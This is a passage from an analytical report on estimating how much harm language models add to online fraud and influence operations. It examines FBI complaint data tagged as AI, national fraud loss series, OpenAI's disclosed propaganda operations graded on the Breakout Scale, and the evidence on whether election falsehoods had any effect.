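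The correction formula gives a true share for 2023 of between 0.9% and 1.9%, using the 2021 figure as the false-positive rate and the detection rates from the earlier tests, which ranged from 50% to 99%. The false-positive rates in those tests ranged from 0.25% to 5.8%, and using the highest would make the estimated share for 2023 negative.

In a sample of posts about the American election, the same method flagged 0.44% as machine-written in January 2024 and 2.39% in the first days of November. People's writing habits probably didn't change enough in ten months to explain the increase, though posts from election week may differ from January's in other ways.

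### Replacing old spam or adding to it

Spam can be 51% machine-written without having increased at all. If criminals used to send 100 human-written emails and now send 49 human-written and 51 machine-written ones, models have only replaced other ways of writing. If they still send the 100 human-written emails and have added 104 machine-written ones, the share is the same but people get about twice as much spam.

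There is little sign that easily generated text has caused a large increase in phishing. APWG recorded 425,808 phishing websites in June 2026, its highest monthly total since April 2023, when it recorded 597,789. The record is imperfect and counts websites, not emails, but if there had been such an increase, we would expect the later figures to be well above the earlier ones.

A polished email does not necessarily work better than a rough one. In the Braunschweig trial by Czybik and colleagues, the generic email written by a model did no better than the one written by a human. Personal details did help, but criminals still handle them badly. Hoxhunt's analysts often found unfilled placeholders such as "##victimdomain##" in place of details about the recipient, and these placeholders became no rarer during 2025. Models may help more with getting emails past filters, since a gang that can reword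 an email endlessly has more chances to get one through.

Criminals may also use models simply because everyone else does. When Macko and colleagues ran their detectors on English news articles about American elections, the detectors flagged 3.27% of the fake articles and 2.61% of the real ones as machine-written. Workers in the scam compounds, too, used ChatGPT mostly to help with conversations they would have had anyway.

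Finding a low share is more useful than finding a high one, because it limits how much harm machine-written text could have caused. If models wrote about 2% of the false posts that fact-checkers examined in 2023, removing those posts would have prevented only about 2% of the harm, unless they reached far more people than the rest or were far more convincing.

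## Reading fraud statistics: what the reported losses can show

Detectors can estimate how many scam messages a model wrote, but not how much money people lost to them. Most loss figures come from victims who file complaints and from banks that record the payments. In 2025 the FBI began separately counting complaints that mention AI.

### How a complaint becomes a statistic

Americans who lose money online can report it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). IC3's analysts review complaints when they think it appropriate, and set the crime type and an adjusted loss. Each complaint gets only one crime type. If someone answers a phishing text and ends up putting money into a fake investment, the loss may well count as investment fraud, so the phishing total leaves out much of the money stolen with the help of phishing messages.

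A complaint can also carry descriptors, which are labels for a tool or medium such as cryptocurrency or AI. IC3 uses them only for tracking, and they can be added only after someone has chosen a crime type. The investment total therefore already includes investment scams tagged as AI, so adding the AI losses to the crime-type totals counts those losses twice.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to include a section on AI. The FBI applies the AI descriptor to a complaint when "information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence". It applied the descriptor to 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints (2.2%), and these accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in losses (4.3%). The FBI didn't use the descriptor in earlier years, so these figures can't show a trend.

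| Crime type | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints | All losses of that type | Share that mentions AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0m | $8,649m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | $3,047m | 1.0% |
| Tech support | 574 | $19.5m | $2,135m | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | $19.0m | $929m | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8m | $1,315m | 1.4% |
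| Employment | 691 | $12.6m | $363m | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10.3m | $216m | 4.8% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1m | $798m | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9m | $122m | 2.4% |
| All complaints, including other types | 22,364 | $893.3m | $20,877m | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI losses. Outside it, complaints that mention AI account for only about 2% of losses.

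The FBI's AI figures don't quite add up. Its full list of crime types contains 13,496 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $799 million, which is 8,868 complaints and $95 million short of its totals. IC3's page for Alabama has a row called "No Lead Value", apparently for complaints without a crime type. Such complaints might account for the missing ones, although a descriptor such as AI is supposed to require a crime type. They probably don't account for the missing money, because the losses in that row are zero. The FBI also gives two different figures for losses in complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency, $659 million in one table and $742 million in another. These gaps don't change the rough size of the total, but they are a reason not to quote it to the nearest dollar.

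### What a mention of AI can mean

Someone who pays a well-written fake invoice usually can't tell that a model wrote it. Hao and colleagues estimated that models wrote at least 14% of the business email compromise messages that Barracuda caught in April 2025, yet only 0.5% of complaints about this fraud mention AI. This is more likely because victims seldom recognize machine-written messages than because few of those messages succeed.

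The tag also includes scams in which no model wrote anything. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the American consumer protection agency, describes cases against companies that lied about what their AI products could do, including their ability to make customers money. A person who lost their savings to a fake AI trading robot would naturally mention AI in a complaint, even if a human had written every message. Since most of the tagged losses are in investment fraud, such cases could account for a large part of the total, but the FBI doesn't report how large. Other victims may wrongly guess that they were talking to a machine.

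The same tag covers text, cloned voices and faked video. The FBI describes AI in investment scams as including both chat messages and fake videos of celebrities, and it doesn't divide the $632 million between them.

We can learn little from the tag about how often models were involved, because nobody has measured how often victims notice a model's involvement or how often they suspect it wrongly. Suppose they notice it 5% of the time and never suspect it wrongly. By the formula for correcting a detector's mistakes, 2.2% of complaints mentioning AI would then mean that models were involved in 44% of cases. But if 2.2% of victims would mention AI whether or not a model was involved, the same figure would be compatible with no involvement.

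The FBI compares the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Gressel and colleagues' interviews with insiders from the scam compounds suggest that this is true, but the gap itself isn't evidence for it, because it would look the same if most investment scammers had never used a model.

Even when a complaint is correctly tagged as involving AI, the victim might have lost the money anyway. Complaints that mention AI report an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This is mostly because investment fraud, where losses are large, makes up 19% of the AI complaints and only 7% of all complaints. Among investment complaints alone, the average is $145,000 for those that mention AI and $117,000 for the rest. Some of that difference may arise because people who lose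 more write longer accounts, which are more likely to mention AI.

### Victims who never complain

The FTC cites a finding that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. After adjusting for unreported losses, the FTC estimates that Americans lost as much as $195.9 billion to fraud in 2024, about 16 times the $12.5 billion they reported.

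Multiplying the $893 million by 16 does not give a reliable estimate of what AI fraud costs Americans each year. The result, $14 billion, would carry over every error in the tag and assume that people who mention AI are as likely to complain as everyone else. The 4.3% share is a little safer to use, because underreporting doesn't change it if victims of every kind of scam are equally likely to complain, but complaint rates may differ by type of scam. If victims of romance scams complain less often than victims of fake invoices because they are more embarrassed, and scammers use models more in romance scams, the share is too low.

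### Losses before and after ChatGPT

Another approach is to ignore the tag and look for a change in total losses after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Four national series include data from before and after that date. The British series comes from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banks' trade body. Its most relevant figures are for authorised payments, which victims make themselves after being deceived. The Australian series, from the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026), combines reports to government bodies, a victim support charity and the banks.

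| Year | FBI | FTC | UK Finance (authorised payments) | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2bn | about $3bn | £421m | no figure |
| 2021 | $6.9bn | over $6bn | £583m | A$1.8bn |
| 2022 | $10.3bn | nearly $9bn | £485m | A$3.1bn |
| 2023 | $12.5bn | over $10bn | £460m | A$2.7bn |
| 2024 | $16.6bn | $12.5bn | £484m | A$2.0bn |
| 2025 | $20.9bn | $15.9bn | £576m | A$2.2bn |

American losses reported to the FBI grew by about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022 and by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The total doubled in the second period, but a chart that began in 2022 would leave out the faster growth before it. In dollars, losses rose by an average of about $3 billion a year in the first period and $3.5 billion a year in the second. Neither measure shows an obvious break in 2022. The FTC's figures don't provide independent confirmation, because the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center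 (IC3) contributes its complaints to the FTC's database.

People who defraud Australians could use the same models, but reported losses in Australia fell by 30% between 2022 and 2025. British losses fell for a year after ChatGPT's release and have only now returned to about their 2021 level.

This doesn't prove that language models had no effect. The pandemic may have inflated the earlier growth, in which case losses might have levelled off without language models, and there is no country without them to compare. But the totals make a very large effect hard to believe. If models had doubled Australian losses by 2025, losses without them would have fallen by 65% in three years. Australia tightened its defences, but a fall that large would have been an extraordinary success.

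### Which scams grew

Email fraud has not grown the most of any type of fraud, although we would expect it to have done so if models mainly helped criminals write better emails. Losses from business email compromise reported to the FBI were $2.9 billion in 2023 and $3.0 billion in 2025, and complaints about phishing and spoofing fell by more than a third. In Britain, losses from invoice scams were the lowest since the series began in 2020. In a subset of cases that UK Finance analysed, scams that started with an email fell from 12% of the value of British authorised fraud in 2022 to 7% in 2025. Banks' checks on who owns an account may have held these losses down, so criminals may have been sending better emails and still earning less from them.

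The growth has come from scams that depend on winning the victim's trust. Investment losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025, nearly half of the overall increase. British investment losses rose by 40% in 2025 alone, and romance losses by 23%. Language models could save the most labour in these scams, so they may have contributed to the growth, but other explanations fit the figures at least as well. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to the scam compounds of Southeast Asia. Cryptocurrency also makes it easier to move large sums abroad, and complaints involving it accounted for 54% of all losses.

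In the same year, Australian losses to investment scams and romance scams each fell by 11%. The use of language models doesn't easily explain why the same kind of fraud rose sharply in Britain and fell in Australia. But part of the Australian fall may only reflect a change in how scams were classified. Losses in the five largest categories fell by a combined A$133 million while losses to "other" scams rose by A$290 million, so some investment scams may have been counted as "other".

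Changes in reporting complicate every series:

- Investment and romance scams can take years to come to light, and UK Finance records the loss when the bank confirms the fraud. Some of the 2025 increase therefore belongs to earlier years.
- The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) announced that its database had gained 70 data sources in 2025, which could raise the number of reports without any more fraud.
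- In Australia, losses reported to the financial regulator rose by 45% in 2025, perhaps because it simplified its form and because many victims of a single case complained individually.
- Losses that the FBI records for cryptocurrency recovery scams, in which criminals offer to get a victim's money back, may include what the victim lost in the first scam.

Revisions can remove a trend. UK Finance's first figures for 2024 showed a 20% fall in authorised fraud cases, as Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reported. In the 2026 edition, the fall is 0.4%. UK Finance also raised its figure for 2024 losses from just over £450 million to £484 million. Comparing 2025 losses with the original 2024 figure would give a rise of about 28%, instead of 19% with the revised one.

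Some increases also come from larger losses per fraud, with little change in the number of frauds. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) found only a marginal rise in the number of fraudulent transactions. The FTC attributes much of the American increase to people who lost $100,000 or more. If language models make scam messages easier to write, there should at first be more attempts and more victims, so these figures are weak evidence that mass-produced messages caused the increases. They could still reflect more persuasive conversations.

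### Checking a claim about AI fraud

Claims about AI fraud often repeat one of these official figures without its definition. The quickest check is to see what the number counts in the original table. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million in investment losses as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, but the FBI had only recorded that the complaints mentioned AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", but the true total could be lower, because victims can mention AI when it played no part in the loss as well as fail to notice it when it did. Chen, Wu and colleagues quote about $10.3 million for phishing losses involving language models. That figure appears to come from the phishing row of the same table, which counts mentions of any kind of AI.

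A reported total can also cover many more kinds of scam than the one in the headline. ReverseAU's *AI Voice-Clone Scams Drive $2.18B in Australian Losses for 2025* combines the National Anti-Scam Centre's total for all scams, including fake invoices and fake investments, with a claim about cloned voices from a company that sells personal alarms to elderly people. The official total is sound, and the warning may be too, but the headline links them without any evidence that voice cloning caused the losses.

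City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* makes a similar unsupported inference from British data. UK Finance sorts losses by type of scam, by payment method and by where the contact began, but these categories don't show whether the scammer used AI. The article treats the two-thirds of cases that began online as a reflection of AI use. But that share has fallen every year since 2022, when it was 78%, so by this reasoning scammers would be using AI less.

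Vendors' data need more care because outsiders usually can't inspect them. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, contributed to a foreword to the UK Finance report. The foreword reports a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025 and describes criminals using AI to scale up their attacks. UK Finance's count of authorised fraud cases rose by 7%. Both figures can be right, since UK Finance counts only cases in which someone lost money and the banks may have stopped most of the extra attempts. BioCatch's software may also have flagged more activity as scams. The foreword doesn't define an attempt or say how many attempts involved AI, so we can't use the 62% figure to estimate how much AI contributed.

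Judging a forecast also requires working out what would happen if existing trends continued. Suppose a company predicts that Americans will report $42 billion in losses in 2028 "as AI transforms fraud". The FBI's total has grown by about 27% a year since 2022, and three more years at that rate would bring it to $42 billion without any assumption about AI. A forecast of AI losses alone has an even weaker basis, because the FBI has published only one year of figures for them. If the 2026 figure is higher, some of the rise may come from people being quicker to suspect that AI was involved.

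## Judging whether influence operations and election falsehoods had an effect

Scam victims can usually tell that they have lost money, but people whose opinions have shifted because of an influence operation usually don't know it, so there are no complaints to count. Investigators who uncover an operation can see where its content appeared and roughly how many people viewed it, but they often have little other evidence.

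SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from the think tank of a French business school, argues that influence can only be assessed rigorously as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. Marginal harm is defined by the same comparison. Views, shares and press mentions matter only if they help to estimate that change in behaviour.

### Grading an operation by how far it spreads

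Investigators often grade operations on the six-category scale that Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). An operation first plants its content in a community, such as the followers of one hashtag. A breakout happens when people outside the operation carry the content into a new community. An operation gets a higher grade the further its content spreads.

| Category | Criterion | Example |
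|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish campaign in 2017 posted 15,000 tweets within minutes and died out in hours |
| Two | One platform with breakout, or several platforms without | A pro-Chinese spam network had hundreds of accounts on three platforms, but only its own accounts reacted |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakouts on more than one | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
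| Four | Mainstream media repeat the content | Reuters briefly reported an Iranian operation's false story about Qatar's World Cup |
| Five | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | The musician Roger Waters repeated a false claim about a Syrian rescue group |
| Six | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The chair of the Democratic National Committee resigned in 2016 after Russian hackers leaked its emails |

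Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, designed the scale to measure potential impact. An operation has to reach people before it can change their minds, and outsiders can observe its reach while it is still running. But a politician may repeat a claim without persuading anyone. Hostile coverage also counts toward an operation's category. British tabloids quoted an anti-Muslim tweet from a fake Russian account, often to condemn it, and the operation still reached Category Four.

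Even an operation in the top grade, Category Six, can have almost no effect. In May 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and told one side to bring guns, which put the operation in that category. Fewer than a dozen people joined the anti-Muslim protest, about 60 came to oppose it, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo points out that we can't tell whether the organisers would have called this a failure, because we don't know what they wanted.

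Raw audience figures don't measure influence either. News outlets reported that up to 126 million Americans could have seen the agency's Facebook posts between 2015 and 2017, but that figure doesn't show how often each person saw them or what they thought afterwards. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Nature Communications*, surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users during the 2016 campaign and checked which posts by Russian accounts could have appeared in their feeds. About 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most heavily exposed users were already strong Republicans. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. A survey of that size could miss a small effect, but it makes a large one unlikely, at least on Twitter.

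### What the operations disclosed in 2026 achieved

An AI company can see the instructions that propagandists type, which most investigators can't. OpenAI bans the accounts it catches and publishes case studies. Its 2026 case studies include *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August) and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October). OpenAI grades operations on Nimmo's scale, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) lists the grades from October.

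| Disclosed | Operation | Observed result | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Comments and articles defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Some articles in regional news outlets, single-digit engagement on typical Facebook posts | Low Four |
| February | Pro-Russian articles about African politics, many under the name of an academic who doesn't seem to exist | 53 articles online under that name, little response on social media | Low Four |
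| February | Posts for Rybar, a Russian propaganda network | Wide spread on social media, no mainstream coverage found | High Three |
| June | Chinese comments and cartoons about American tariffs and technology | Little or no engagement | One |
| August | Russian promotion of a fake research institute | Few views on most posts, 10,000 to 20,000 followers on typical Telegram channels | Low Three |
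| October | Iranian articles under invented bylines | Almost 100 articles in real outlets | Four |
| October | Comments by the same Iranian operation | Few likes, views or replies | Two |
| October | Russian-run research centre in Latin America | Press coverage, fact-checks and official denials | Five |

The Rybar case comes closest to an experiment. One operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six of them later appeared on six different X accounts. The tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while the one from an account with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concludes that the accounts' popularity probably mattered more than the use of AI.

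That seems right, although follower numbers don't explain the whole gap, because the larger account also got between three and four times as many views per follower. A model wrote all six tweets, so we can't tell from them whether a person's tweets would have done better or worse. But writing by a model clearly wasn't enough to give an unknown account an audience. Nimmo had made the same point when OpenAI published its first report on influence operations, telling Michigan Public (2024) that AI can increase volume and improve translation but doesn't solve the problem of distribution.

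The model played an even smaller part in the August case. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Fortune (2026) found that some of the listed experts had died before the institute was founded, and one living author didn't know the site was using her name until Fortune contacted her. The institute rejects the claim that it isn't a legitimate think tank. The operators could have done most of this without a language model, since they were copying articles and borrowing names.

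### Articles by journalists who didn't exist

The Iranian operation had more success with distribution. Its operators invented seven journalists, mostly American, and gave several of them social media profiles. They wrote drafts in English and asked ChatGPT to compare them with a publication's submission guidelines, suggest revisions and write an email to the editor. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), about a dozen outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026.

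Mina (2026) points out in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that the 100 articles were mostly commentary, and that their arguments weren't necessarily false. Readers were misled about who was making those arguments. Someone who read a sound criticism of American policy under a false name may have been misled only about its author. Counting the articles as 100 pieces of misinformation would therefore overstate the harm from false claims and miss the harm from deceiving readers about the source.

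The outlets also varied in how much credibility they lent the articles. Some articles appeared in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where users can publish without an editor's approval. Editors accepted others. The publisher of the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, ran a column by the invented freelancer Ervin B. Hoskins because it came from PeaceVoice, a service that had supplied the paper for years. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). That is the largest number of the page's followers who could have seen a post, and we don't know how many read an article.

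The same operation also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments, but almost nobody responded to them. With the same model and the same aims, the operators reached Category Four with articles that editors published, but only Category Two with comments they posted themselves. Comments and long articles differ in other ways, but OpenAI reports that, across the 30 operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that get into real media also tend to spread further than those that rely on fake accounts.

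This complicates the claim that AI doesn't help with distribution, because better English may help an article reach readers when editors decide what gets distributed. Darren Linvill, who studies propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, according to Bot Mutiny. But the Florida publisher relied on a supplier it trusted, and a well-written draft by a human could have exploited that trust just as well. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how many pitches editors rejected before and after the operators began using ChatGPT.

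### The first Category Five

The Russian operation disclosed alongside it used AI even less for public content. Its operators ran the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform in Latin America, through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, produced most of the centre's material. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to polish reports to their superiors, but also to help write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

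In one case, the operators claimed to have posed as the regional education authority and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The grade depends partly on how the assessor reads the criteria. OpenAI may have chosen Category Five because of that reaction, since Nimmo's definition of a celebrity includes politicians. An assessor could argue for Category Six because false claims from the operation also led to official denials, which are arguably concrete actions.

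None of this shows that anyone in Peru or Poland changed their mind about Ukraine. The operators' own reports aren't reliable enough to show it either. The operators have a reason to exaggerate because they must justify a budget, and OpenAI found them taking credit for events they had nothing to do with.

When OpenAI published its first report in May 2024, no operation had gone above Category Two, as The Decoder noted. The later rise to Category Five does not appear to be evidence that AI has made propaganda more effective. OpenAI says the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and used AI to make some of the work easier. As more people use chatbots for office work, competent propagandists will use them too, so the operations OpenAI catches will include better ones even if no operation has improved.

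The sample is also incomplete. OpenAI can only catch people who use its models, and the most careful operators may run an open-weight model on their own computers. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish, and sometimes it has a stake in them. For example, the June report covered Chinese accounts that blamed data centres for rising electricity prices and others that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked user data. OpenAI says it found no meaningful breakout and presents no evidence that opinion moved. If opposition to data centres grows, it would be wrong to credit the campaign, because Americans were already arguing about the issue.

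### More articles, equally believable

DCWeekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet, is a rare case of a propaganda operation that can be compared before and after it adopted a language model. The site had mostly copied articles from elsewhere. In September 2023 it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them, which was revealed by traces of the site's instructions to the model in some of the published text.

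*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after it began using AI. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. When people were shown articles from both periods, those written with AI were about as credible and persuasive as the earlier ones.

This is good evidence that a model can raise output without lowering quality, but weaker evidence of harm. The site's staff or budget may have changed at the same time, and there was no similar site without AI for comparison. The survey also couldn't measure whether more articles brought more readers. If the same audience just had more to choose from, doubling output would have changed very little.

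DCWeekly's best-known success was helping to spread a false story that Ukraine's president had bought two luxury yachts. The BBC reported in December 2023 that members of the US Congress had repeated it. That one story got further than the thousands of rewritten articles around it, although those articles may have made the site look more like a real newspaper. It is unclear whether the story changed any votes. Congress approved about $61 billion in further aid related to Ukraine in April 2024, but it might have done so sooner without the story.

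Official tallies of AI use can track its adoption in influence operations, but they also can't show whether the operations persuade more people. The European Union's diplomatic service, for example, records foreign influence incidents and notes where the operators used AI.

### Elections in 2024 and 2026

Before the 2024 elections, many commentators expected a flood of convincing fakes. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) examined the cases that WIRED had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some campaigns used AI to translate a candidate's speech, for example, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid arrest. They argued that someone could have made content like the deceptive half cheaply without AI, using an actor, an editing program or a real picture with a false caption.

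The review was a useful correction, but it covered only cases that journalists had noticed. Most were images, audio or video, so the review shows little about text. Neither the review nor the absence of an obvious scandal can show how many voters any of the 78 cases persuaded.

Much better AI tools were available by the American midterms of November 2026. The Brennan Center had shown that several image generators would make convincing election fakes. By October, political advertisers had run 220 AI-generated advertisements worth over $137 million. That was a little over 1% of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had forecast in 2025 for political advertising over the whole election cycle.

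The $137 million doesn't measure harm either. An advertisement can use AI images without deceiving anyone, and one from a named sponsor isn't a covert operation. Most of the cost of a political advertisement is usually airtime. If a campaign would otherwise have bought the same airtime for an ordinary attack advertisement, the marginal effect of AI is the difference between the effects of the two advertisements. That difference could be close to zero, or negative if viewers dislike the look of AI images.

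A month after the vote on 3 November, there is still little evidence about whether influence operations or falsehoods affected the result. States take months to update their records of who voted, and the large academic surveys that match answers to those records come out later still. The result alone doesn't show an effect, although people will be tempted to infer one from it until those data are available. A candidate who loses narrowly after an opponent runs an AI advertisement might have lost without it, and one who wins might otherwise have won by more.

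Researchers could make a better estimate by using the boundaries of television markets. People on either side of a boundary often live in similar places and vote in the same race but see different advertisements. If an AI advertisement ran on only one side, and the two sides' votes differed more than they had in earlier elections, that would be some evidence of an effect. To separate the effect of AI from that of advertising in general, researchers would also need an ordinary advertisement with the same message to have run somewhere comparable.

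### The case that the fears are overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) responded to three predictions about language models, which were that they would produce more misinformation, better misinformation, and misinformation tailored to each reader. On the first, they argued that supply had never limited how much misinformation people saw. There was already far more false content online than anyone could read, and most people saw little of it because they weren't looking for it. Someone who reads 50 posts a day still reads 50 after a million new falsehoods appear, so a new falsehood can reach them only by displacing another post, which might be about sport, a family photograph or an older falsehood.

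Their second reply was that quality matters less than it seems, because people who want to believe that an election was stolen will accept a blurry photograph with a false caption, and others will doubt even a polished article. They also argued that tailoring a message adds little persuasive power and that sending each person a different one is still difficult. Later trials have supported the claim about persuasive power. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information barely increased a chatbot's effect.

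*Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), an essay by Simon and Altay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, extended the argument to elections. Voters have party loyalties, personal experience and many other sources of information, so a single message rarely changes their choice. Research on ordinary campaigning supports this. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on contact and advertising in American general elections and estimated that the average persuasive effect on candidate choice was zero. To change votes, a covert operation with a few thousand followers would have to be more persuasive than professional campaigns with far more money.

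The sceptics' strongest argument is the one about demand, which fits nearly everything in OpenAI's reports. Their argument about persuasion has weakened. Chatbots now change more minds in a conversation than skilled human debaters do, so sceptics can no longer safely assume that the message itself will be unpersuasive. They now rely more on the difficulty of getting people into such conversations, and on the fact that most of the effect fades.

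The sceptics' argument depends on attention being a fixed limit, so it would count against them if researchers tracked what a panel of people saw online and found that false content took up more of their time whenever its supply grew. A field trial would also count against them if covert AI accounts changed how people voted and those people weren't paid to take part. Velez and colleagues' eight-week trial came fairly close to that design and found almost no effect, which favours the sceptics, although it tested a restrained chatbot on one policy.

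### The case for concern

Most of the operations in OpenAI's reports used AI to do old work faster, so their poor results may be little guide to how well methods that nobody has used at scale would work. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of operation, in which a single operator would run thousands of personas, each with its own history and memory. The personas would join real communities, take part for months, learn which arguments worked and coordinate without repeating one another. People often judge what is normal or acceptable by what others around them seem to think, so a swarm could have an effect just by making a fringe opinion look common, even if none of its posts were persuasive.

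Some evidence suggests that AI personas can persuade people who haven't signed up for a study. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. Their draft reported that the comments persuaded people three to six times as often as human ones, measured by the awards users give to commenters who change their minds. After moderators and users protested, the researchers decided not to publish. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because people come to that forum to be persuaded and giving an award takes little effort. But it does show that members of a busy forum failed to notice AI personas for months.

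A platform that discovered a swarm could test the prediction about swarms by comparing the communities the swarm had entered with similar ones it hadn't. If opinions and participation had changed no more in the communities it entered after months of activity, the worry about false consensus would look much weaker. The comparison would require data that only the platforms hold.

Local races are another reason for concern, because the argument about scarce attention is weaker where there is little else to read. Thousands of reporters cover a national election, while a county may have one weekly newspaper. Fewer votes can also decide a local race. If a council candidate leads by 100 votes, 51 people switching sides would reverse the result. At Chen and colleagues' rate of one person persuaded per 20 chatbot conversations, that would take about 1,000 conversations. This rate comes from a policy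 question, and persuading people to switch candidates would probably be harder, but a few thousand conversations in one county is much more realistic than a million across the country.

The same applies to languages and countries that platforms and journalists monitor poorly. The two operations OpenAI reported in February targeted Argentina and several African countries. In both, news sites published the operators' articles even though their social media posts failed. We know about these operations because the operators used ChatGPT. To find out how many others there are, researchers would have to pick local elections and smaller languages at random and search them thoroughly, rather than search only where someone has already raised an alarm. If they found hardly any operations, this part of the argument would be much weaker.

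Trust may erode too slowly for any single trial to detect. People who learn that articles, comments and research institutes are often fake may start to doubt the real ones. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) found that politicians can already exploit such doubt. Politicians who dismissed a true written report of a scandal as misinformation regained some support, though the tactic didn't work against video. It doesn't require AI, but the audience has to find the excuse plausible.

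It will be hard to show that language models have sped up the decline of trust in news, since trust was falling in many countries long before ChatGPT. A faster decline after 2022 would be weak evidence. It would be better evidence if trust fell faster among people who had encountered more machine-written fakes than among similar people who had encountered fewer. If it fell no faster, we should doubt that the fakes were responsible.

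### Harm to people who are not the audience

Some operations barely try to persuade the public. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that seek to go viral but has shown limits with others. The Chinese user who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and was refused, also described efforts to silence dissidents. The user said operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI couldn't confirm how the complaints were sent, but X had restricted his account, and copies of it appeared in search results. Other operators spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for a dissident who was alive.

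An operation like this could score low on the scale and still achieve its purpose, because it only needs to affect its target. The same is true of a case Mina describes from an Anthropic investigation. An operator gave the company's model Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his style, then used the results in conversations with people who didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted impersonator. Only a few people may have seen those messages, but if one of those people revealed a name to the wrong person, the harm could be severe.

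Not all of these cases show that models add to the harm. The Chinese user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit reports about harassment that hundreds of staff were carrying out, and some of it dated from 2023. The Iranian impersonation is stronger evidence, since reading 8,400 posts and learning to write like their author would take a person weeks. An assessor could look for this harm by asking dissidents how often someone impersonates them, whether they have stopped posting and whether contacts have cut ties with them. If those rates stayed flat while operators adopted language models, that would suggest the models were saving labour without doing much more damage to the targets.

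Small effects on elections are also hard to detect. To have a good chance of detecting a one-point difference in vote choice between people who saw an operation and people who didn't, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group. For a tenth of a point, they would need nearly four million in each group. Some elections are decided by less than that, so an operation could change the result without any survey being able to detect it. Bad weather or a misprinted ballot could do the same, however, and an effect too small to detect is not evidence for predictions of mass persuasion.

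## Estimating how much of the harm the models add

For fraud, we can use the share of scam messages that language models write, and how much better those messages work than the rest, to roughly estimate the harm the models add. We can't measure it directly because we can't observe how much less money victims would have lost in 2025 without the models.

### The attributable fraction

In what follows, p is the share of attempts that use a model, and R is the success rate of those attempts divided by the success rate of the others. If one email in 1,000 succeeds without a model and two in 1,000 succeed with one, R is 2.

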